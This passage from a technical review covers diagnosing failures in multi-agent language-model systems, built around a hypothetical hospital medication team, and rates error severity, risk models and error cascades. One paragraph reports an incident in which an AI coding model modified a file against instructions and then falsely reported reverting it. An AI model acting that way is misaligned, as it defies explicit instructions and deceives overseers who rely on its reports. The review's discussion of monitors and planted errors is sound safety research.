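Some faults can be detected only by knowing what normally happens. For example, a 50,000-word response would be suspicious if the same request usually returned 500 words. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore gave some of the models a clean run of the same task to compare against. For Qwen3-14B, this raised detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. Its overall score for the first three guesses rose by about 11 points.

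The clean run didn't help with guardrail faults. One explanation, though incomplete, is that a working guardrail approves harmless requests, so its approval in the clean run looks the same as one forced by a fault. But the benchmark defines the fault as approving a *forbidden* request, which a working guardrail should have blocked in the clean run. Either way, the hospital can't tell from a recorded approval whether the guardrail applied its rules, so it would have to repeat the check, for instance by comparing the drug in the order with the allergy field.

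Clean runs also made altered tool outputs harder to detect, by 5 to 15 points. A wrong but plausible value is hard to pick out because many harmless details also differ from the clean run. A hospital will rarely have a matching run for a real patient unless it reruns the case on a test system.

### Shortening the trace

The complete traces in AgentChaosBench have a median length of about 108,000 tokens, and the longest has about 638,000. Most of the small models couldn't read them, so Zhang, Li and colleagues reduced each span to one line with its ID, type, name, status, duration, output size, number of identical calls and a short preview of the output. This cut one span from 13,802 characters to 245.

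For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the short version cut the cost of diagnosing all 275 traces from $16.45 to $1.91. Accuracy was about the same, at 24.8% with the short version and 21.6% with the full traces.

A one-line view works for spotting slow tools and repeated calls, but the preview of the Reader's summary would probably be too short to show that the allergy is missing. TrajDebug keeps more of the text, giving the model the current step in full, a medium-length summary of the previous two and a brief note on each earlier one. When Qi and colleagues cut off long traces instead, average accuracy on customer-service and coding runs fell from 39% to 18%. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) first gives the model only basic details, such as step numbers and agent names, and the model has to request the full text of each step it needs. This saves space, but the model must choose the right step before reading its text.

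### Whether there is a single culprit

In the central case, the run would have succeeded if the Reader had written a complete summary, if the Planner had asked about allergies, or if the Checker had looked at the original record. The decisive error is defined as the earliest of these omissions, which gives one answer but doesn't show that the others matter less.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* measured how much experts disagree when asked to mark every faulty step in a run rather than just one. Three experts independently annotated 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked the other 56%. The experts sometimes disagreed about the right approach, for example whether an agent should search the web before writing code. Oversights probably also explain some of the disagreement, since the Magentic-One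 runs averaged 33 steps and each took about half an hour to annotate.

The study argues that language models score badly on Who&When because the benchmark accepts only one answer per run. That is plausible for runs with several defensible answers, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that even Who&When Pro accepts more than one answer for some runs. But the single-answer rule can't explain the poor results on AgentChaosBench, where the researchers inserted the fault.

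Tools can also disagree because they look for different things. Who&When generally labels the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the one that best explains the bad outcome. When Bi and colleagues examined AgentScope's apparent errors with GPT-5.1, they found that in many cases it had picked a later step in the same chain of events.

*Causal Agent Replay* instead divides the responsibility between agents by estimating Shapley values, which are used in game theory to share credit among contributors. Suppose the summary lists the allergy, but the Planner ignores it and the Checker misses the conflict. Correcting either agent would prevent the order. Whichever agent an engineer corrects first gets all the credit, because correcting the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two possible sequences gives each agent half the credit.

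*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* recommends collecting several diagnoses, preferably from different developers' models, and ranking the steps by how many diagnoses name them. It scored these rankings against the experts' on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. On the Magentic-One runs, rankings from one diagnosis by each of three models scored 0.48–0.50, compared with 0.37–0.44 for three diagnoses by the same model and 0.13 for a random ranking.

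### Choosing a repair or assigning blame

An engineer choosing a repair can test a diagnosis by making the repair and rerunning the task. A wrong diagnosis wastes some time, and one that is off by a step may still lead to the right repair. Qi and colleagues had an agent retry its failed tasks with advice based on TrajDebug's diagnosis, which raised the average success rate from 78% to 89%. Advice from a model that had only read the failed run raised it to 87%, so TrajDebug's more careful diagnosis added little. Part of the gain may also come from the second attempt itself, which the comparison can't rule out because it doesn't include a retry without advice.

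Advice from past failures also raised success on new tasks, by almost 6 percentage points on average with TrajDebug. Advice based on the simpler diagnoses lowered success on airline tasks by 3 points, so the hospital should test a repair on other cases before keeping it.

Patterns across many runs can be more reliable than individual diagnoses. In the original Who&When study, all three ways of using GPT-4o correctly identified the web surfer as the agent that the annotators blamed most often in the Magentic-One runs. But the annotators had blamed the web surfer for many of the crashes that the content filter caused, and rewriting the web surfer's instructions would not have fixed those crashes.

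Assigning blame requires much stronger evidence. When Zhang, Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro twice on the same traces, its first choice of fault changed in 48% of cases, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. Qi and colleagues advise users to check important diagnoses by hand. If the patient is injured, an inquiry may have to decide whether responsibility lies with the company that supplied the Reader or the hospital staff who set the 200-word limit. A model's diagnosis can suggest where to look first, but the inquiry should base its finding on the Reader's recorded input and instructions.

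## Rating how serious a detected error is

A pharmacist who learns that the Reader left out a line of the record needs to know how severe the error is to decide whether to stop the order at once or leave the problem until tomorrow. An error's severity is how bad the resulting harm would be if it occurred.

### Failed tasks and dangerous errors

Whether the task failed and whether someone could be harmed are separate questions. The medication team can produce all four combinations of answers:

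| | Nobody could be harmed | Somebody could be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeded** | The team orders doxycycline from a complete summary | The team correctly orders doxycycline, but the summary omits the penicillin allergy and the harness saves it for the patient's next prescription |
| **Task failed** | The order has the wrong ward's billing code | The team orders amoxicillin for the allergic patient |

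A monitor trained to predict task failure will probably miss the top-right case, in which the next Planner to read the saved summary may choose a penicillin. If the harness deleted the summary after each run, this error would stop being dangerous once the doxycycline order was sent.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, describe a similar case at an airline. An agent changes a booking correctly, but skips the identity check because the caller gave a booking reference. The caller really is the account holder, so no harm results, but someone who guessed a reference could get past the agent in the same way.

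Sometimes the harm takes months to appear. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) collected 547 safety failures from public reports about AI coding tools. In one, a developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a development dataset, and the setup seemed to succeed. Six months later, the developer received a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30.

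### What makes an error serious

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) proposes three factors for deciding how closely to monitor an agent. Stakes are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Affordances are what the agent's design allows it to do, such as choosing its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions.

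These factors also help to rate a single error, although the published examples need some interpretation. In those examples, summarising content is low-stakes and work that affects someone's health is high-stakes, but the Reader does both. The hospital should use the higher rating, because the Planner bases prescriptions on the summary. Reversibility can also change during a run. Anyone with access has ten minutes to cancel the amoxicillin order, but nobody can reverse the dose once the patient has taken it. Affordances matter in the doxycycline case, where the saved summary is dangerous only because the team keeps a memory between prescriptions.

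#### Labels for consequences

Some test sets for agents label the consequence of an error separately from its cause. *AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) uses one label for the kind of mistake, such as a wrong tool or a misread observation, and another for its impact: an unsafe side effect, a privacy leak, a wrong final state, an unnecessary cost or no impact. The labels are separate because the same mistake can have different impacts in different contexts.

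Eight language models chose the expected impact label for 77–88% of 400 short traces. However, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote both the traces and the expected labels, and no human checked them, so the result mainly shows that models tend to agree with one another.

Models did much worse on a harder test with human-checked labels. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 synthetic traces, 497 of them unsafe, and sorts harm into ten categories, including privacy, financial, physical and psychological harm. GPT-5.4 recognised 87% of the unsafe traces but named the right category of harm in only 30%. A small model trained to diagnose agent traces named the right category in 41%. Three human annotators matched the benchmark's labels 85% of the time on average on a sample of 50, so the categories are reasonably clear.

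The category of harm doesn't show how severe an error is. "Physical and health harm" covers both a mild rash and a fatal allergic reaction. The category could help a monitor decide whom to alert, such as the pharmacist or the privacy officer, but not how urgently.

#### Severity classes

Safety standards rank failures by the severity of their consequences and require more severe failures to be rarer. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of aviation, which classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and sets a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires both more rigorous development and a lower probability of failure where the consequences are worse.

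Pharmacists use comparable classes for prescriptions. *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists* classifies 384 queries about prescriptions as potentially lethal, serious, significant, minor or no error. Nineteen were potentially lethal, and five of those involved a missing prescription, the kind of danger hazard H-2 covers.

Severity classes have to suit the work the system does. Al Hasan and Biswas rated their coding incidents from 1 to 5 by the damage and the effort needed to repair it, with 5 for immediate and irreversible harm. The $2,400 bill scored 5, but a hospital would be unlikely to put it in the same class as a fatal reaction. They rated 326 of the 547 incidents (60%) as 4 or 5. People are more likely to report serious incidents, so the share among all errors is probably much lower.

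### A short decision procedure

Together, these criteria suggest four questions for the monitor:

1. Can the error lead to one of the hazards on the hospital's list from the present state? If not, log it for routine repair and stop. If there is no way to tell, continue as if it can.
2. What is the worst loss that could follow: minor, serious or potentially lethal?
3. Until when can someone still prevent that loss?
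4. What else could the agents do with the wrong information? If they could use it again, include those uses in the rating.

Suppose the team also writes to the patient's family doctor, and the paragraphs of the letter run together. The procedure treats this quite differently from the dropped allergy (times are illustrative):

| Question | Badly formatted letter | Dropped allergy, amoxicillin ordered |
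|---|---|---|
| Can it lead to a hazard? | No, every drug and dose is still readable | Yes, a live order could injure the patient |
| Worst loss | Not needed | Death from an allergic reaction |
| Time limit | Not needed | Dispatch at 14:12 |
| Further use | Not needed | The saved summary could affect later prescriptions |
| **Result** | **Routine repair** | **Potentially lethal: stop the order before 14:12, then correct the summary** |

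The question about hazards comes first because reversibility alone would give the wrong priority. Partnership on AI counts sending a message as irreversible, so the letter would seem more serious than an order that the pharmacist can still cancel. But the letter could be lethal if the formatting error moves the doses in a table down one row, so that each dose appears beside the wrong drug.

The pharmacist's final check doesn't lower the severity class, because it makes the harm less likely without making an allergic reaction any milder. Risk combines the two:

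risk = probability of harm × severity

It is useful to record the probability that an error causes harm and the severity of its worst outcome, as well as their product. For example, the probability that amoxicillin reaches the patient changes as the order moves through the pharmacy, while the worst outcome stays the same. Estimating that probability requires a model of what happens next.

### Compliance and harm severity

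Rabanser and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent's record over many runs. A language model checks each run for violations of rules set in advance, such as verifying a customer's identity. Compliance is the share of runs without a violation:

C = runs without a violation / all runs

Their harm score covers only the runs with a violation. Each violation gets a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high, and each run counts by its worst violation. If w is the average weight of these runs, the harm score is

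H = 1 − w

so a higher score means milder violations. The safety score is 1 minus the risk, which is the probability of a violation times its average severity:

S = 1 − (1 − C)(1 − H)

They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and multi-step reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, agents change bookings and issue refunds. The tests used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier research had found errors in the other 24.

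The newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Most violations had low or medium severity, and severe ones were rare.

The tests were too small to show how rare severe violations are. Each model ran each of the 26 airline tasks five times, for a total of 130 runs. If a model caused a severe violation once in 1,000 runs, there would be an 88% chance of seeing none in 130. At that rate, the hospital would have about ten severe violations a day in its illustrative 10,000 daily runs.

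### How an average hides severe errors

Suppose two agents each complete 100 runs. Agent A commits a minor violation in seven runs and a severe one in another. Agent B commits severe violations in two runs and no minor ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, C | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Average weight, w | (7 × 0.25 + 1) / 8 = 0.344 | 1 |
| Harm score, H | 0.656 | 0 |
| Safety score, S | 1 − 0.08 × 0.344 = 0.9725 | 1 − 0.02 × 1 = 0.98 |

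Agent B looks safer than Agent A even though it caused twice as many severe violations. The formula simplifies to 1 minus the total weight divided by the number of runs. Agent A's weights add up to 2.75 and Agent B's to 2, because Agent A's seven minor violations outweigh Agent B's one extra severe violation.

This result is partly due to the chosen weights, which treat one severe violation as equal to four minor ones. If a minor violation counted for less than one-seventh of a severe one, Agent A would score higher. But lowering the weight of minor violations only increases the number needed to outweigh a severe one. Even at a weight of 0.01, 101 runs with billing errors would outweigh one run that killed a patient.

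The harm score alone doesn't solve this either, because an agent can get a better score by making additional minor mistakes. If Agent B also made minor mistakes in eight other runs, its average weight would fall from 1 to 0.4, and its harm score would rise from 0 to 0.6.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a related reason. That score averages three other measures, which assess whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes, and has confidence that matches its results. If safety were a fourth equal part, Agent B's two severe violations would lower the total by only 0.005, and slightly more consistent behavior could make up for them. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent can behave safely 99% of the time and cause a catastrophe the other 1%, so they treat any decline in safety as a violation of a separate, hard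 constraint.

Their safety score is still an average, so the hospital should also count the violations in each severity class and set a limit for each. Both agents would fail under a limit of zero potentially lethal errors in 100 test runs, whatever their scores.

### Language models as judges of severity

The severity ratings in these tests came from GPT-4o, which read each trace and scored every error from 0 to 10. Rabanser and colleagues then converted the scores into weights, but their names for the levels don't match the ones in the judge's instructions:

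| Score | Name and examples in the judge's instructions | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5–3 | Low: wrong output, minor failures | 0.25 |
| 3.5–5.5 | Medium: resource problems, repeated failures | 0.25 |
| 6–8 | High: exposure of personal data, security problems | 0.5 |
| 8.5–10 | Critical: destructive operations, data loss | 1 |

An exposure of personal data that the judge calls "high" therefore counts only half as much as a destructive operation. The examples suit computer systems better than hospitals. An order for amoxicillin is a "wrong output", which the instructions list under low severity. The judge must also consider potential impact, so it might still give the order a high score, but a hospital would need to write its own scale.

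Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the language model they rely on may itself be unreliable, and they leave checking its ratings against human judgment to future work. Other studies have compared models with experts, mostly on easier questions.

Some of the best figures come from *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and human judges with safety expertise agreed well on whether agents had behaved safely, with Cohen's kappas of 0.72 and 0.82. But the study covered only 25 cases for each of two agents, and the judges labelled each case safe or unsafe without rating severity.

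In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a language model rated the harm in 100 counselling dialogues from 1 to 5. Two experts judged each dialogue only as harmful or not, so the study counted every rating of 2 or more as harmful. The model agreed with the experts 78–87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.33–0.39. One verdict was much more common than the other, so even guesses would often have agreed. The comparison also doesn't test whether the model can tell a 3 from a 5.

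The most relevant evidence comes from conversations about suicide. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* compares models' ratings of chatbots' replies with clinicians' ratings, using three classes: best practice, suboptimal and high potential for harm. Of 106 ratings that the clinicians agreed were in the most harmful class, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 23% and GPT-5.2 missed 15%. GPT-4o underestimated the risk in 4.5% of all comparisons with individual clinicians and overestimated it in 3.9%.

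None of these studies tested whether models can rank the severity of errors made by a team of medical agents. Newer models may do better, but the hospital would have to check that on its own cases.

#### Experts disagree too

Human severity ratings are an uncertain standard for judging a model's ratings. In a trial described in *Medication-related problems identified by community pharmacists*, pharmacists rated 28% of 354 medication problems as high severity. An independent pharmacist who reviewed the same problems gave that rating to only two (0.6%). A model could therefore agree almost perfectly with one set of ratings and badly with the other.

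Researchers often combine several ratings to reduce such differences. In *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study*, a physician, a nurse and two pharmacists scored 67 errors, and their average score determined whether each error was minor (below 3), moderate (3 to 7) or severe (above 7). But averaging can obscure one rater's warning. If one pharmacist recognises a lethal interaction and gives it a 10 while the other three raters give it a 2, the average is 4, or "moderate". Letting the highest rating trigger a review would be safer for a live order.

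Language models also differ in how they use the same rating scale. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) takes the median of several models' ratings from 0 to 5, leaving out each model's ratings of its own runs. Its main measure is the share of runs rated 3 or higher, which depends less on how each model uses the rest of the scale. A hospital could likewise ask a model whether an order needs to be stopped, rather than rely on the difference between a rating of 7 and a rating of 8.

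### Fixed rules or judgment in context

The simplest fixed rule assigns a severity to each type of action. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) uses a program to rate agents' actions on a scale from L0 to L6, with tags for features such as reversibility and the use of special privileges. It then has three language models rate 188 runs from plain descriptions without the tags. The comparison measures agreement and whether each model tends to rate too high or too low. A hospital should also measure this tendency, because underrating a lethal error is much worse than overrating a harmless one.

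The main argument against relying on fixed rules alone is that severity depends on context. Deleting a database table may be a disaster in a live system but routine on a test copy, and showing a customer's address is a privacy breach only if the wrong person sees it. Rabanser and colleagues use a language model to rate severity because they consider the possible harms too varied for rules. In the medication team, a rule that gave every omission from a summary the top rating would stop an order even when the summary had left out only an old knee operation.

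Fixed rules are fast, give the same answer every time, and let investigators see exactly why the monitor did or didn't stop an order. They also don't depend on an agent's account of its own work. In one incident that Al Hasan and Biswas describe, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed a configuration file despite an instruction not to modify existing code, then falsely reported that it had reverted the change. A judge that considers whether an agent recovered from its error might rely on this report and lower the rating, but a program that compares the two versions of the file would detect that the change was still there.

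The hospital can use fixed rules to set a minimum severity rating and judgment to raise it. If an order conflicts with the allergy field, the error is rated potentially lethal. Some minimum ratings will be too high because the allergy field is out of date, but only a pharmacist, not a language model, should be able to lower them. For errors that no rule covers, a model can propose a rating, and a pharmacist reviews any error the model rates as serious.

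## Predicting what an error will lead to

An impact model takes an error and the current state of the run and estimates which hazards could follow, how likely each one is and how soon it could happen. In the dropped-allergy example, the hospital wants to know how likely the patient is to be given a penicillin, and how soon. The simplest impact models trace the error from one agent to the next.

### Following the error through the team

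The dependency graph that helps to trace a fault back to its source can also help to predict where an error could spread. Each agent after the Reader, and finally the pharmacist, either stops the error or lets it through.

Suppose the Planner passes the error on by proposing a penicillin with probability 0.9, the Checker misses the conflict with probability 0.2, and the pharmacist misses it with probability 0.1 (all illustrative). If the Orderer submits everything the Checker passes, and every dispatched penicillin counts as harm, the probability of harm is

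0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018

The estimate changes as the run goes on. Once the Planner has proposed amoxicillin, the first factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 0.02. Once the Checker has passed the order, only the pharmacist can still catch the error, and the probability rises to 0.1. If the Planner proposes doxycycline instead, the probability drops to 0 for this order. The model can also add up typical durations. If the order usually goes out two minutes after the summary, the drug leaves the pharmacy about twelve minutes after the error.

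Real teams often have loops, for example when the Checker sends a proposal back for revision. Yu and colleagues handle loops by giving every call to an agent its own node, so a Planner that is called twice appears twice and all the arrows point forward in time.

### Checks that share a source

The figure of 0.2 assumes that the Checker can see the allergy. In the central case it reads the same faulty summary as the Planner, so it would catch the conflict only by luck. If it misses the conflict with probability 0.95, the probability of harm is

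0.9 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.086

which is almost five times as high. If the pharmacist also depends on that summary and misses the conflict with the same probability, the result is 0.81.

The probability that several things all happen is the product of their probabilities, as long as each one takes into account everything that has already happened. Using the Checker's average miss rate is therefore a mistake, because a Checker can miss 20% of all conflicts and still miss nearly every conflict that a faulty summary hides. For the same reason, another check lowers the risk much less if it relies on the same information as the checks before it.

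Yu and colleagues measured how much this matters using questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. They put errors into either the input shared by all the agents or the input of a single agent, and tested three Qwen models in six kinds of team. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average when all the agents received the error, but by about 2 to 4 when one did. The dropped allergy is closer to the shared case, because both the Planner and the Checker depend on the summary.

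Agents can also share a weakness without sharing any information. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. They accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models. A Checker built on the Planner's model should therefore get a higher miss probability than one built on a different model. Using more accurate models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that their errors overlap more.

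### Bow-tie diagrams and ReSonAte

A bow-tie diagram has one dangerous event in the middle. The threats that can cause it are on the left, its possible consequences are on the right, and the barriers that can stop the sequence are on the lines between them.

For the medication team, the central event could be hazard H-1, a live order that could injure the patient. One threat is that the Planner proposes a conflicting drug because the summary lacks the allergy. Another is that the Planner ignores an allergy listed in the summary. The Checker is a barrier before the central event, and the pharmacist is one after it.

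Engineers usually draw these diagrams at design time and leave them unchanged. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, made them usable while a system runs. In ReSonAte, the frequency of each threat and the strength of each barrier depend on the current state s, which consists of known faults, conditions in the environment and the readings of the system's monitors. With two threats, the calculation is

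R(event) = R₁(s) × m₁(s) + R₂(s) × m₂(s)

R(consequence) = R(event) × m₃(s)

where R₁ and R₂ are the frequencies of the threats, m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that the barriers against them fail, and m₃ is the probability that the last barrier fails.

Suppose, using illustrative figures throughout, that each of the two threats occurs five times a day, and that the Checker misses 95% of the conflicts that the summary hides and 20% of the others. There are then 4.75 + 1 = 5.75 dangerous live orders a day. If the pharmacist misses 10% of them, about 0.6 a day get through. If a monitor detects a long queue at the pharmacy, and the pharmacist misses 30% under that pressure, the estimate rises to 1.7 a day. If the monitor has already detected an error, the threat is certain, and the miss rates of the same barriers give the probability that this particular order causes harm.

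#### Tests on simulated vehicles

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte on a simulated self-driving car. The threats were a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The central event was approaching an obstacle too fast, and the consequence was a collision. The neural network that steered the car was the barrier against both threats, and automatic emergency braking was the last barrier.

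The network's chance of success depended on seven monitor readings. Six showed whether each of the three cameras was blurred or blocked, and the seventh measured how unfamiliar the scene was. The brakes depended on the amount of rain and on a working radar. To estimate the network's reliability, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulated scenes in which only one threat could occur. If n scenes had, say, a blurred left camera, and the central event followed in k of them, they estimated the barrier's chance of success as

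1 − (k + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula, Laplace's rule of succession, avoids estimates of exactly 0 or 1 when there is little data. They then combined the readings, treating them as independent.

In 608 test runs, the car had 0.829 collisions a minute on average. ReSonAte's estimates rose with the number of actual collisions, but they were too high when the predicted rate was above one a minute. Hartsell and colleagues also compared ReSonAte with a fixed estimate of 0.829 for every run. The log-likelihood, which measures how well the predictions fit the outcomes, was −709.8 for ReSonAte and −740.7 for the fixed rate. They call the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but it is the logarithm of one. On average, ReSonAte gave the actual outcome of each run a probability about 5% higher than the fixed rate did. This improvement is modest, but the comparison favoured the fixed rate, which was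 calculated from the test runs themselves.

Each risk estimate took 0.3 milliseconds. The monitors that supplied the readings were much slower, and lengthened each control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

The other test, on a simulated underwater vehicle, was preliminary. When a thruster lost power, the estimated probability of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the vehicle redistributed the work among its thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet compared these estimates with actual collisions.

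Two of ReSonAte's assumptions would cause problems in the medication team. The formula assumes that barriers never fail for the same reason, but a faulty summary can make both the Checker and the pharmacist fail. The hospital could handle this by including "the summary lacks an allergy" in the state and estimating each barrier's strength in that state. The diagrams also allow only straight chains on either side of the central event, so a summary that the harness saves and reuses for later prescriptions would need its own diagram.

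### Possible, certain or ruled out

Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis*, predict consequences without any probabilities. They describe each quantity only by how it deviates from normal:

Δx = sign(actual x − normal x)

so Δx is +, 0 or −. The model of a component lists which deviations can occur together when it works and when it has a particular fault. A program joins these models into a model of the whole system, then checks each hazard. The hazard is certain if it occurs in every behaviour that the model allows, ruled out if it occurs in none, and possible if it occurs in some.

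They tried this on a model of a truck's drive train. A clutch stuck open while the truck is braking weakens the braking, because the engine can no longer help to slow the wheels. If the retarder, an auxiliary brake, is stuck on while the truck is driving, the truck may accelerate less or slow down, so the program lists both as possible. They use another model to work out what the truck could hit. Too much acceleration could injure somebody on a distant pedestrian crossing if the truck is going fast, but not if it is going slowly.

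The program produced its tables in less than a second, compared with several hours by hand. Dobi and colleagues report no missed hazards and no false ones, but this result covers only the faults and situations in their model.

In the medication team, the deviation is that the summary lists fewer allergies than the record. Before the Planner has chosen a drug, a live penicillin order is possible. If the Planner chooses doxycycline, a penicillin order is ruled out. Once the Checker has passed amoxicillin, a penicillin order is certain as long as the Orderer works normally. Even then, an injury is only possible, because the pharmacist can still stop the order. The monitor needs no miss rates to reach these conclusions.

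The method would be difficult to apply to agents, though. Dobi and colleagues consider only the danger from commands that software sends to physical parts, and they leave out cases where it gives the driver wrong or incomplete information. In an agent team, most errors spread through such information. It is also hard to list everything a language model might do with a faulty summary, and under a cautious model of its behaviour, almost every hazard would count as possible.

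Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, proposes building a qualitative risk model into a robot so that it can track steps towards danger and back from it. The same error can have different effects depending on the current state. For example, an airbag that goes off by mistake startles and distracts a human driver, but when the car is driving itself, only the blow from the airbag matters. The framework is theoretical, and its examples come from vehicles and robots.

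### Playing out the rest of the run

Another way to predict the outcome is to let the agents finish the task in a copy of the system. The harness saves the run just after the Reader's summary, connects the copy to a fake pharmacy and continues it, say, 20 times. A program then compares each order with the allergy field in the record. If 17 of the 20 copies order a penicillin, the estimated probability of that outcome is 85%.

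This doesn't require separate probabilities for the Planner and the Checker, and it includes any revisions they make together. But the copies can't include the pharmacist, so the hospital still has to estimate how often a person would miss the conflict. The copies also have to finish in time to be useful. Even if none of the 20 copies orders a penicillin, the true probability of such an order could be as high as 14%, based on the usual 95% confidence limit.

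Simulation can also expose false assumptions before operation. Innes, Ireland and colleagues (2023), in *Anticipating Accidents through Reasoned Simulation*, use the example of a car that locks its doors while its wheels are turning. A formal proof shows that this keeps the doors locked whenever the car is moving, but only if a moving car's wheels always turn. The engineers then use a driving simulator to look for conditions where that assumption fails, such as a skid. The hospital could similarly test the Reader on records of many lengths to find those where the summary omits an allergy. So far, the method is only a proof of concept, based on the car door example.

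### Error cascades in language-model teams

ReSonAte, deviation models and this search for false assumptions have been tried only on vehicles. Research on language-model teams has its own models of how errors spread, but most of it measures wrong statements and answers rather than harm.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, treat a false claim rather like an infection. If sᵢ(t) is the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t, then

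sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. β is the probability that one such agent passes on the claim in a round, and δ is the rate at which agents drop it. For example, if β is 0.5 and an agent reads two others that both rely on the claim, it adopts the claim with probability 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

To measure how far an error spreads, the researchers put a false notice about a relocated data source into the first agent's instructions. In five of six agent frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in some teams with a reviewer. In LangGraph, the infection rate was 100% when the error began with the supervising agent and 9.7% when it began with a worker.

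These results probably overstate how easily ordinary errors spread, because models are trained to trust their instructions. When Xie and colleagues put a bare false claim into an ordinary message, it usually reached the final result in fewer than 12% of runs. β therefore depends on both the team and how the error enters it.

They also propose βρ > δ as an early warning sign that an error will tend to grow. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the connections between agents feed back into one another. In a one-way chain like the medication team, ρ is 0, so the test never gives a warning, even though the dropped allergy can travel all the way down the chain.

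#### Predicting which teams are sensitive

Yu and colleagues tested whether measurements of single agents can predict how a whole team will respond. Their method, REPA, runs the same task with and without an injected error. A language model scores how much each agent's input and output have changed, from 0 to 1, in four respects such as factual errors and invented content. REPA then fits two formulas for each agent:

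change in input = A × (injected error and changes in earlier agents' outputs)

change in output = M × (change in input)

where A and M are tables of numbers. Applying the formulas in the order of the run predicts the change in the final output. In a simplified version with one number per agent, if the Planner passes on 0.9 of a change and the Checker 0.5, then 0.45 of it reaches the end.

REPA predicted the order of sensitivity well. Its predicted order had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.85 with the measured order for the three Qwen models, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a formula that went straight from the injected error to the final output. REPA was hardly any better than this direct formula at predicting the size of the change. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.26 for the formula.

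The hospital could use a method like this to compare two designs for its team, but not to find the probability that a patient will be harmed, because Yu and colleagues say the scores are not probabilities of failure. They checked how reliably the language model assigns scores to changes, but that check doesn't cover the scores behind these predictions.

#### A study in which errors faded

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result in *Hallucination Cascade*. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

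The improvement may have little to do with the chain. The published averages are consistent, to six decimal places, with GPT-5.3 always coming first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The last agent may have scored best simply because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims. The score also covers only claims that appear in the text, so leaving out an allergy doesn't lower a summary's score.

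### Where the probabilities come from

The hospital could estimate miss rates by planting errors, as Yu and colleagues did. They found that about 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable results. The choice of errors to plant matters a great deal.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether language models can find errors in a clinical note when they also have the consultation transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling a correct note from one with added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. The most sensitive method they developed has the model list the facts in the transcript and look for each one in the note. It caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of correct notes.

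A Checker that compares the summary with the full record might therefore miss most omissions, and a miss rate of 0.2 measured on altered facts would be far too low an estimate for them. Checking whether the proposed drug conflicts with the allergy field should be much easier, because the Checker has something specific to look up.

The dropped allergy is also a plausible error. Fox and colleagues report a related audit of 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, where 31% of the notes had at least one confirmed failure. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

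Miss rates also go out of date. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer obvious errors, and that their wrong answers are more coherent, which makes them harder for a checking model to catch. If the hospital upgrades the Planner, it should measure the Checker's miss rate again. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) adds that agents can do well on a complex task and then fail unexpectedly elsewhere, so good results on one kind of case may not carry over to another.

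Little outside evidence is available to fill the gaps. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) cites a review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting. The reviewed studies rarely reported what happened to patients when the AI failed.

#### Rare events

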